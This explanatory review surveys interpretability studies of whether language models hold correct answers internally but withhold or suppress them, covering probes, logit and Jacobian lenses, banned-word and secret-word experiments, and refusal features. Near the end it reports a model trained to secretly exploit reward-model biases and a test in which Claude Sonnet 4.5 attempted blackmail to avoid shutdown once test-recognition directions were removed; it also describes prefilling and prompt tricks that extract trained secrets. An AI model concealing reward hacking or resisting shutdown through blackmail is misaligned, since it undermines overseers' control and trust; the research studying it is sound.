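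Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so their outputs also contain information about their errors. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. The remaining signal couldn't be recovered from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

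*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much internal states add to a predictor that already uses the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding internal states raised the AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, although probes did well on their own. Internal states could add little on this task because the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen.

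*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that internal states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. The paper argues that this is unsurprising because a model's internal states must encode whether it will refuse a question, since they produce the refusal, but need not encode whether its answer is correct, which depends on the world.

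### Recall and truth

A probe that detects errors may be detecting whether the model recalled something rather than whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate the difference with two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may say that he was born there, because of the same association that lets it correctly say he studied there.

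To separate the two kinds, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error:

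| Score used for LLaMA-3-8B | AUC, unassociated errors | AUC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probes detected errors well when the model had recalled nothing relevant, but poorly when it had recalled the wrong association. Training the model to refuse also worked less well on the second kind of error. The model refused 82% of new errors of the first kind after training on that kind, but only 33% of new errors of the second kind after training on those.

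Some of the similarity between correct answers and associated errors comes from the method, because an answer counts as an associated error only if it depends heavily on the subject. Cheang and colleagues partly address this by altering the states at the subject and at the last token, which also had similar effects on both groups. On associated errors, the last-token probe still scored 0.69, against 0.49 for the answer's probability. The states therefore contained some information that the probability lacked, but too little to identify these errors reliably.

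Results also depend on the test data. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) used more realistic data, including true and false statements based on models' own answers. They only partly confirmed earlier findings, and probes generalised poorly to the model-generated statements.

### What a probe learns from its training

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up patterns in the test that the language model doesn't use. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear probe trained on a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics from a language model's internal states better than the model did in text. The examples might have helped by teaching the probe what range of values to expect. The paper reduces this concern by training the probe on other statistics. With no labels for the statistic being estimated,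 the probe still gave better estimates than the model's text answers.

A probe can also look better than it is when it is compared with a weak output score. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported a large gap between internal states and output, but they compared their method with only one kind of output score.

In one study, researchers used 50 questions to calculate the average difference between a model's internal state after a right answer and its state after wrong ones. For each new question, they chose the answer whose state lay farthest in that direction. This raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, from 48% to 80%. The 48% came from choosing answers by the probability the model assigned to their text after the question, without a list of options in the prompt.

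In Gekhman's experiment, P(True) did better than probabilities of this kind in every setting. A stronger output score, such as one that lets the model choose from lettered options, might therefore have narrowed the gap on ARC-Challenge too.

The gap was largest on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the direction raised scores by 38 to 52 percentage points in the five models tested. The direction may reflect patterns specific to this test. In three small models, a direction calculated from TruthfulQA raised scores on the test by 38 to 45 percentage points, while one calculated from ARC-Challenge raised them by only 5 to 13. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA tend to be familiar misconceptions, and 50 labelled examples may be enough to train a probe to reject them.

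The three output scores in Gekhman's study judge each answer separately. A score that let the model compare all the candidates side by side might reduce the 40% gap, particularly since P(True) already reduced it in Llama.

Evidence from other multiple-choice tests is mixed. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, report that models often answer wrongly even though their internal states encode the right answer. They identified separate parts of the residual stream for knowledge and for prediction, and aligning the two brought the models' answers closer to the encoded knowledge. But Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, cites the same paper as finding a near-zero gap between encoded knowledge and answers on ARC and on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

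These studies use different controls, and each one tests a different alternative explanation:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Train the same probe on random labels | The probe can fit the examples without any real signal |
| Use only the text of the question | The wording gives the answer away |
| Use a different model's states | The question is easy or hard for most models |
| Compare with several output scores | The output already contains the information |
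| Use wrong answers of the same type | The probe recognises a city, for example, but not the right city |
| Test on new subjects and other tasks | The probe has learned the training facts or the style of the test |

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a separate paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested whether the first token of a right answer was readable in the middle layers of models that went on to choose another token. They used the logit lens, a corrected version of it and a trained probe, and counted the right token as readable only if it scored above wrong answers to the same type of question. They also trained a control probe on random labels. The right token was still readable in a substantial share of the failures.

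A technical mistake can distort such measurements. An earlier version of the paper applied the model's final rescaling step twice. Read this way, the final state matched the model's actual first choice in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. After the correction, it matched in 96% to 100%. Checking that the reading method reproduces the model's real output is therefore a useful first step.

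### How answers form across layers

If late layers often suppressed right answers, the internal states should favour the right answer in the middle of the network and the wrong one at the end. Rana tracked these states through four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, such as countries and languages. For each answer, Rana computed a centroid by averaging the states for all the questions to which a model gave that answer, rightly or wrongly. Rana then checked at every layer how often the state for a new question was closest to the centroid of the answer the model eventually gave.

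This share jumped at a single layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later peaked at 94%. Across the models, it was only 6% to 8% when Rana shuffled the answers, and 11% to 18% in a version that used only the spelling of the question.

The internal states matched the answer the model gave more closely than the true one. Near the end of the network, the centroid method identified the given answer from these states in 86% to 94% of cases. With centroids built from true answers, it identified the true answer in 61% to 75%, which is 6 to 13 percentage points above each model's accuracy. This gap isn't clear evidence of hidden knowledge, because the two figures aren't directly comparable. The centroid method chooses from a short list of answers of the right type, while the model has to answer freely.

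Rana then looked at "near misses", in which a model gave a wrong answer but usually chose the right one when given four options. These made up 52% to 60% of the errors in the three larger models and 6% in the smallest. In a near miss, the right answer's centroid was typically the closest or second closest to the state at the layer where the jump occurred.

The final output contained about the same information. Ranking the right answer by its distance from the state at that layer separated near misses from other errors with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82. Ranking it by its final output probability gave 0.77 to 0.82 and did slightly better in three of the four models. If later layers had generally lowered the rank of these right answers by a lot, the output ranking should have separated near misses less well. In these models, the right answer more often seems to have been a close second from the middle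 of the network onwards.

Correcting a model's wrong answer by changing its internal state doesn't prove that the state already encoded the right one. Rana moved the state late in the network from the wrong answer's centroid to the right answer's, and the models then answered correctly 83% to 97% of the time. Random moves of the same size produced the right answer 2% to 4% of the time. But moving the state towards a randomly chosen third answer made the models give that answer 82% to 95% of the time. The experimenter supplies the answer in both cases, so the test shows only that the model uses this part of its state.

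Ruscio and Thompson explain many of the readable failures they studied by the logit difference between the right token and its strongest rival. If the rival scores higher, the model outputs it instead of the right token, even if a probe can find the right token in earlier layers. To test how much support the right token lacked, they changed the final state to favour it as strongly as it typically does when the model succeeds. In most of the models, this made the right token score highest in the majority of failures. However, most of the full answers were still wrong, and they note that such edits don't identify what caused the original error.

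### Why a gap is not yet evidence of suppression

The difference in average accuracy between a probe and a model's output doesn't show how often the model might encode a correct answer but output a wrong one. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk on disagreements between probes and outputs, gives the example of a model that is 70% accurate and a probe that is 75% accurate. That 5-point difference could arise if only the probe is right on 15% of the questions and only the output is right on another 10%. Some of those disagreements could simply be errors by the probe or the model.

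A gap that survives every control would still be compatible with all four explanations for a missing answer. Gekhman's probe reads the model's state after someone has supplied the right answer. The model may recognise "Volvo Buses" in its input even if no component produced that answer in response to the question alone. The same is true of the first-token cue. A probe that finds the answer in a middle layer or at the subject's name doesn't show that the information reached the position where the model forms its output. If it did, the probe can't show whether a competing answer scored higher or a later component suppressed it.

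To show that a model suppressed the right answer, researchers have to find that answer in the model's internal states during the same run that produced the wrong one, without supplying it themselves. They then have to identify a component that lowered the right answer's score or blocked its path to the output.

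## Models told or trained not to say a word

Researchers can look for a suppressed answer more easily if they choose what the model should withhold, either by telling it not to say a certain word or by training it to keep a word secret. They then know which word to look for inside the network. They also know that the model could otherwise produce the word, so they don't need a probe to establish what it knows. They can run the same model without the restriction and compare the two runs.

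### A forbidden answer

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang and colleagues asked Llama-2 to complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". One version of each prompt banned the right answer, "California", and the other banned a wrong one, such as "Florida". Banning the right answer lowered its odds a thousandfold, and the researchers tried to find which of the model's 1,057 components caused the drop.

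They took the vector that one component wrote under the ban on "California" and inserted it into the run with the ban on "Florida", leaving the other 1,056 vectors unchanged. If p is the probability of the right answer, then

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

importance of a component = log-odds after the swap − log-odds before it

They ranked the components by this number and swapped them in cumulatively, starting with those that most lowered the odds of the right answer. After 35 swaps, the right answer was as unlikely as under a real ban. The larger Llama-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, needed 36 and 34 swaps, although they have more components. Thirty-five is about 3% of the smallest model's components, but it is a lot for such a simple rule. If all 35 contributed equally to a thousandfold drop, each would cut the odds by only about 18%.

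The ranking alone doesn't prove that these components push the right answer down, because the log-odds would also fall if a component raised the scores of wrong answers. Of the 35 components, 28 are attention heads and 7 are MLPs. The heads' weights provide better evidence. The ten most important heads gave an average of 19.6% of their attention to the banned word, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. Wang and colleagues also passed tokens through each head's OV circuit and compared the circuit's effect on the token it read with its effect on other tokens. The average score was −1.22 for the top ten heads and 0.12 for the rest, so the important heads tend to make the word they attend to less likely. They also attend to that word more when the model would otherwise have predicted it, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small.

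The heads vary a good deal. The most important one, L18H9, gave 57.1% of its attention to the banned word and had a score of −2.5. L31H27, which ranked twelfth, gave the word 0.04% of its attention and had a score of −0.4. L19H13 attended to the word more and suppressed it more strongly than L31H27 did, but wasn't among the 35. An analyst therefore couldn't have identified the 35 components from attention and weights alone. L18H9 is slightly past the middle of the 32 layers and L31H27 is in the last, so the suppression isn't confined to the end of the network. Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain why even one of these heads attends to the banned word.

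The suppressor heads can attend to the wrong word. With an irrelevant ban on the word "floor", the model completed the Golden Gate Bridge statement with "California" 96.3% of the time. When the researchers changed the opening instruction from "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability of "California" fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the output of only the top suppressor head made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%.

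This is one of the clearest cases of a suppression mechanism hiding a correct answer. Nothing in the prompt banned the answer, the model gave it reliably before the change, and restoring a single head recovered about a quarter of the lost probability. But the researchers designed the prompt by hand to cause this failure, so the case doesn't show how often such failures happen by accident.

Models can also say a word they were told not to say. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested single-word bans on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts. The ban lowered the word's probability when the model obeyed, but lowered it much less, or not at all, when the model said the word anyway. The banned word emerged only in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28 layers.

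### A secret word that is not in the prompt

A prompt that bans a word has to name it, so a researcher who finds the word inside the model may only have found a trace of the prompt. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to play a version of the board game Taboo, in which each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it.

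Each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B was trained to hint at a different one-token secret word. Another model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gave hints and the user guessed wrong or asked for more hints. The secret word never appeared in the training data or the prompts, so each model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

The researchers used the logit lens to look for the secret word while the models were giving hints. In the model whose secret was "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37 of 42. The peaks often came at words that were easy to predict from the rest of the sentence, such as "a" or "the". For the main test, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole response, discarded words the model had written, and took the highest-scoring tokens as guesses.

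They also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. With a ready-made dictionary of about 16,000 features, they found one for "smile" that was strongly active at several points in the hints. They compared both techniques with simpler methods that used only the models' text:

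| Method | Success in at least one of 10 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer with "My secret word is", before any hints | 15.0% | 2.0% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95.0% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35.0% | 16.5% |
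| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35.0% | 12.0% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75.0% | 35.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The internal methods found words that the models almost never revealed when asked. The two best text-based methods did better per attempt, even though they had only one guess. Guessing from hints works because the hints describe the word, so it wouldn't help with a model that stays silent.

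The logit lens results are good evidence that the secret was present in the same run in which the model didn't output it. They don't show what kept it out of the text, because a word's probability can fall without anything lowering its logit.

### Simple prompts against internal methods

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) compared elicitation methods more broadly, using three kinds of secret. New Taboo models had the secrets "gold", "moon" and "flag". A second group, based on Gemma 2 9B, learned to give advice suited to a user of one gender while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. A Llama 3.3 70B model learned to follow instructions written in Base64, a text encoding, without revealing their content. The researchers gave the results of each method to a smaller "auditor" model, which had to guess the secret.

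The best methods needed no access to the models' internal states. One was prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the start of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and the model continues it. In another, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. When prompts asked for the secret directly, these methods let the auditor identify the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less.

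Almost no method extracted the secret word from the Taboo models when the prompt asked for it directly. Prefilling worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. They concluded that training had strongly suppressed one specific English token. A model can therefore withhold a word and still be able to express the concept.

The internal methods did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret word. The word was active in only some of these runs. In the others, the model never computed it, even though the same model uses it when giving hints. This complicates the study of suppression, because a model may withhold a word it has learned without suppressing any representation of it.

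Cywiński and colleagues also added random noise to the model's internal states, which might disrupt whatever conceals the secret. This helped only slightly, mainly because the model produced less coherent text that sometimes contained clues.

An earlier draft of this comparison made internal methods look far better on Taboo. The models in that draft had trained only on conversations about their secrets, which left unusually strong traces in their internal states. The final version added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. The 20 models in the first Taboo study also trained only on the game, so the success rates in the table may be too high for the same reason.

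### The white bear study

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of one anyway. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether something similar happens in language models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", followed by an instruction to include a white bear, an instruction not to mention one, or no further instruction. They repeated this for 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm.

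They trained linear probes to detect each concept in the model's internal states. On labelled examples that the probes hadn't seen, the average AUC was 0.86. This measures how well the probes recognise the concepts in general, not how often they found a concept that the prompt had banned. The table gives the average probe score for the main conditions, where 1 means that the probe is certain the concept is present:

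| Where the probe read the state | Not mentioned | Banned | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Average over all tokens, layer 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Tokens linked to the concept, layer 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tokens linked to the concept, layer 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

At the last token, the score for banned concepts peaked in layers 1 to 4 and then fell with depth. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model activates the concept while processing the instruction and later layers weaken it. But when they averaged the score over all tokens, it stayed high through almost the whole network. The fall is therefore specific to the last token and doesn't show that the network as a whole removes the concept.

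The main difficulty is that the ban contains the words "white bear". Layer 0 holds the input vectors before the network processes them, and the probes already scored 0.80 there whether the prompt banned the concept or requested it. At those tokens, the probes could have been detecting the words in the prompt. The wording may also explain the early peak at the last token. In the paper's example, the ban ends with "white bear", while the request ends with "in the description", so the ban's last token is closer to the concept's name.

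Ramnauth and Scassellati tried to rule this out with indirect bans, which described the concept without naming it, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Averaged over layers, Llama's probe score was 0.55, compared with 0.14 for prompts that didn't mention the concept and 0.77 for prompts that requested it. The scores for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were in the same order. This shows that the probes don't depend on the exact words. But a prompt that described a white bear without banning it might have produced the same score. With indirect bans, the difference from the baseline was smallest in the middle layers and larger in early and late ones, so here too it didn't simply fall with depth.

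A few attention heads in the middle layers attended to the concept more under a ban than under a request. The largest difference was 0.068, in head 4 of layer 14. These heads may be counterparts to the suppressor heads in *Forbidden Facts*, but the study didn't measure whether they lower the word's score.

The study also reports that banned concepts still influenced the models' text. Responses were closer in meaning to a concept under its own ban (a similarity score of 0.285) than when the prompt didn't mention it (0.273). But they were closer still when the ban concerned something unrelated, such as flowers (0.297 in the matched comparison), so a ban on white bears moved the text away from white bears compared with a ban on something else. The paper also reports a rate of zero for explicit mentions under a ban, but the researchers excluded responses that broke the ban, so this rate doesn't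 measure how well the models obeyed.

### The Jacobian lens

A method that Anthropic published in July 2026 helps to separate the effect of naming a concept from the effect of banning it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which, like the logit lens, turns an intermediate state into a ranked list of tokens. The two differ by one matrix, J:

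logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Jacobian lens = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Here h is the state at some layer, "norm" is the final rescaling step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents a word in the same direction as the final layer does. J corrects for differences between the two directions. It is the average effect of a small change in h on the final state, both at the same token and at later ones, measured over 1,000 texts.

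For example, a middle layer might represent "orange" in a direction that later layers usually convert into the output direction for "orange". The logit lens checks only for the output direction, so it misses the word. The Jacobian lens applies the usual conversion first, so it ranks "orange" highly. Because J includes effects on later tokens, the lens also picks up words the model could say after the next token. If J is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the two lenses are the same.

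The tokens the lens finds often affect the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranked "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts in Sonnet 4.5.

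#### When the instruction is not to think of something

The researchers told Claude models to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" and varied what they wrote in the prompt about an unrelated concept, such as citrus fruit. They checked whether the concept ranked first in the lens while the model copied the sentence.

- With **no mention** of the concept, it almost never appeared.
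- With a **mention** but no instruction about it, it appeared in most trials.
- An instruction to **concentrate** on the concept raised this only modestly.
- An instruction **not to think** about it left the rate about the same as a mention.
- A statement that the concept was **irrelevant** to the task lowered the rate well below that of a mention.

The comparison with a plain mention, a control the white bear study lacked, suggests that naming the concept explains most of its presence in the model and that the ban adds little. The last result is evidence that an instruction can reduce that presence, depending on its wording. None of these conditions tests whether the model suppresses a word it was about to say, because "orange" is not a likely next word when the model is copying a sentence about a painting.

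In a related test with 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, telling the model not to think about the concept also brought up other words. "Damn" reached the top five in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. In the version not trained as an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%. Neither appeared in either version when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret these words as a sign that the model registers its failure to suppress the thought, but they point out that the instruction itself could have triggered them, whether or not the suppression failed.

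A further experiment tested avoidance more directly. The prompts implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Sonnet 4.5 had to name either the country or a country that the sentence did *not* describe. On 63 such items, the researchers removed the lens direction for the implied answer ("France") at different depths:

| Where they removed "France" | Effect when the task was to name it | Effect when the task was to avoid it |
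|---|---|---|
| 38% to 54% of the way through | Almost none | The model wrongly said it about five times as often |
| 75% to 92% of the way through | The model said it less often | The model said it even less often than before |

Removing the direction for another concept of the same kind at the earlier depth affected avoidance much less. The model therefore seems to use an early representation of "France" to avoid saying "France". A middle-layer representation of a banned word can thus be part of the mechanism that keeps the word out of the answer, rather than a leftover that the network failed to remove. The experiment doesn't identify which later components use this representation or whether they lower the word's logit.

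#### The last layers

In roughly the last 8% of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens readout changes from concepts to the next token. While the model was copying "crookedly", "orange" topped the readout through a range of layers. In the final layers, "edly", the rest of the word, replaced it. The researchers call these "motor" layers because they represent what the model is about to output.

"Orange" disappears from the readout because the final layers mostly represent the next token, and there is no sign that anything suppressed it. The probability of "smile" in the Taboo model could fall for the same reason, so a word's disappearance in late layers is not enough to show that the model suppressed it.

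#### Limits of the lens

The Jacobian lens can show only single-token concepts, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Its readouts are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network, and some later ones are hard to interpret. It is also worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. It is therefore better for detecting whether a concept was present than for measuring when an answer stopped being the top prediction.

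A concept can also be missing from the lens's readout while the model is using it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but line lengths appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked the model for the length. They therefore warn that the lens could fail to detect a well-practised behaviour, including a harmful one.

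### Withholding that no experimenter requested

The results on bans apply most directly to prompts that contain the answer, because the most important heads in *Forbidden Facts* work largely by attending to the banned word. If a question doesn't contain its answer, these heads have nothing to attend to. Copy suppression has the same limit. The heads can also misfire when the answer is in the prompt for another reason, as the added "California" shows.

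Secrets trained into a model don't depend on the prompt, but they may be unusually easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues note that their models learned the secrets in a single round of fine-tuning. Secrets that arise over several stages of training may be spread more widely through the network and harder to read. A Taboo model also has to use its secret to give hints, whereas a model that declines to answer a question may never retrieve the answer.

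The Jacobian lens was applied to a specially trained model that had learned to exploit known biases in the systems that score responses during training, and to conceal this aim. The lens detected "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens detected neither word at the two positions where the Jacobian lens had. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has since applied the Jacobian lens to another specially trained model, to test whether the lens can predict that model's behaviour.

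In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, an automated auditor returned invented search results about Anthropic, and the model didn't mention them in its reply. As the model processed them, the lens readout included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model seems to have left the results out because it had classified them as an attempt to manipulate it. This is a single case, and the researchers didn't remove the directions for those words to see whether the reply would change.

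In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test seems to have kept the model from attempting blackmail, although, as with any ablation, the change itself could have helped cause the attempts.

Models trained to censor certain topics fall between these cases. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests methods of eliciting withheld knowledge on Chinese models of this kind. These models were made for public use rather than for an experiment, so they are a more realistic test than a model trained to hide one word.

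## Wrong and declined answers where the model represents the right one

Claude 3.5 Haiku often gets easy multiple-choice questions wrong if the user first states a harmful purpose. This case is closer to ordinary use than banned words or trained secrets are, because Anthropic built the model for public use and nothing in the prompt forbids the right answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, assembled 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. The model answered all the questions correctly without these statements and 48.1% correctly with them.

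Haiku gave 62 right answers and guessing would give about 64, so judging by its output, it could have been guessing. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Below-Chance Blindness* how clinicians use below-chance scores to identify people who fake a cognitive problem. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. Haiku would have needed about 54 right answers or fewer to make luck an unlikely explanation. Its score therefore doesn't show whether it still had the right answers, and Goel and colleagues looked for them inside the network.

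### How the model normally picks an option

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had already studied how Haiku answers ordinary multiple-choice questions. One question asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. A feature for "correct answer" (a learned direction, like those found by the sparse autoencoders in the Taboo study) was active on "1945". A fairly small group of attention heads attended to that option and carried its letter to the answer.

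Their method also explains why a head attends where it does. The researchers write a head's query and key as sums of features, so that the attention score splits into one term for each pair:

attention score = sum over pairs of (query feature × key feature × interaction)

Each feature here stands for its activation, and the head's QK weights determine the interaction, which can be positive or negative. The full equation also has terms for biases and for anything the features don't capture. In Haiku, features for needing a multiple-choice answer interact positively with the "correct answer" feature, so the heads attend more to the right option. Kamath and colleagues tested this by lowering the "correct answer" feature on one option and raising it on another, which changed the model's answer.

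The feature marks an answer that the prompt supplies, so it doesn't show that the model could have produced the answer on its own. When Haiku judged whether 18+5=23, Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that it first calculated the sum and then compared it with 23. Some attention heads seemed to check directly whether the parts of the equation fit together. The "correct answer" feature may therefore reflect recognition rather than recall, a limit it shares with Gekhman's probe.

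### Three explanations for the wrong answers

Goel and colleagues first considered whether the harmful statement changed which answer the model treated as correct. If so, the "correct answer" feature should have been more active on the wrong option. The feature weakened overall, but it was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. They left the other 7% for future work.

They then ruled out a late flip, in which the heads still select the right option but a later component, such as the final MLP, reverses the choice. This would resemble the late suppression reported in the character-counting study. Here, the heads no longer attended reliably to the right option and often carried the wrong one forward, so the error began before the last layers.

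The remaining explanation was that refusal features interfere with the heads' attention. Under harm pressure, the normal attraction to the right option was still present, but a negative interaction competed with it. On the query side, the interference came largely from one feature, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect". This feature is active in ordinary text when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

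This feature doesn't respond to correctness. The researchers compared its interactions in a typical answer-selecting head with those of 1,000 random feature pairs. Its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible, but its interaction with "harm detection" features, which are active on harmful phrases, was 3.4 standard deviations below the average.

A simplified example shows how this could change the answer. Suppose the head attends only to the right option, which normally has an attention score of 3, and the wrong option, which has a score of 1. Softmax then gives the right option 88% of the head's attention. If the right option loses 2.2 points because it also seems more harmful, its score falls to 0.8 and its share to 45%. The head now attends slightly more to the wrong option, although "correct answer" is as active as before.

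This may also explain why Haiku scored close to chance. Its score would have been close to zero if the mechanism located the right answer and avoided it, but a mechanism that directs attention away from harmful content hides the right answer only when that answer seems sufficiently more harmful than the alternative.

### Undoing the effect

Goel and colleagues tested this account by using steering to reduce the "refuse and redirect" feature, and accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. Changing only the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers had the same effect, and the heads' attention shifted back towards the right options.

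The narrower intervention is the stronger evidence. It left the refusal feature available to every other part of the network, so any later component that had been using it to reverse the answer could still have done so, yet accuracy recovered. The steering also didn't supply the right answer, unlike in Rana's experiment, where moving a model's state towards any chosen answer usually produced that answer.

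The recovered accuracy matches the 93% of cases in which the "correct answer" feature favored the right option. The questions the model still got wrong after steering could be the ones where the feature didn't favor the right option, which would suggest that steering helps only when the model recognizes the right answer. The post doesn't compare the two sets of questions, so the match could be a coincidence.

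Reducing the "harm detection" feature on the right option did not consistently restore the right answer, but increasing it on the wrong option, to make that option seem more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%. This required steering more layers, and earlier ones, than steering the refusal feature did.

Goel and colleagues could not explain this asymmetry. They suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers, or that several harm features would have to be reduced together. Parts of the internal state that their features don't capture also interact with "refuse and redirect", so the description of the mechanism is incomplete.

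The version of the model without assistant training scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so later training must have introduced the behaviour. That training may have created the mechanism or only extended an existing one. The researchers also found signs of similar interactions when users list medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, or ask for a fake invoice, but they haven't tested these cases as thoroughly.

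Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the post like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. It covers one model and one small set of two-option questions. Within those limits, it is unusually complete evidence of suppression. The model represented the right answer in most cases, an identified feature kept heads from attending to it, and weakening that feature brought the answer back. Under the four explanations for a missing answer, this one was "not carried" because something blocked it. The logit lens or direct logit attribution could miss this, because the right answer may never reach the position where a component could lower its logit.

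### Declining by default

Models also often decline to answer, saying that they don't know. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Models with the same accuracy can decline at very different rates. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions, but Llama made up an answer on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama declined most of the rest, while Gemma declined very few questions. These figures don't show how often the models knew the answers to the questions they declined.

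In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found directions inside models that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as a person or thing. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about entities it recognised or invent facts about ones it didn't.

Anthropic researchers extended this finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, reporting that a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. The unfamiliar name strengthened the "can't answer" features, which outweighed features that promoted naming a sport.

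When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". Suppression here let the right answer appear by making the model less likely to decline. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited these features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

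The circuit can misfire when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known paper that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline instead.

The opposite error, in which a model knows an answer but declines because it fails to recognise the name, would hide knowledge. The Jordan experiment makes this plausible, but the researchers induced the refusal artificially. They needed interventions that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline, so the account explains only part of the behaviour.

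Other models may decide differently. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that were answerable or unanswerable, for example because the passage lacked the necessary information. Just before the model's first word, they calculated

margin = highest logit of a token that starts an answer − highest logit of a token that starts an admission of ignorance

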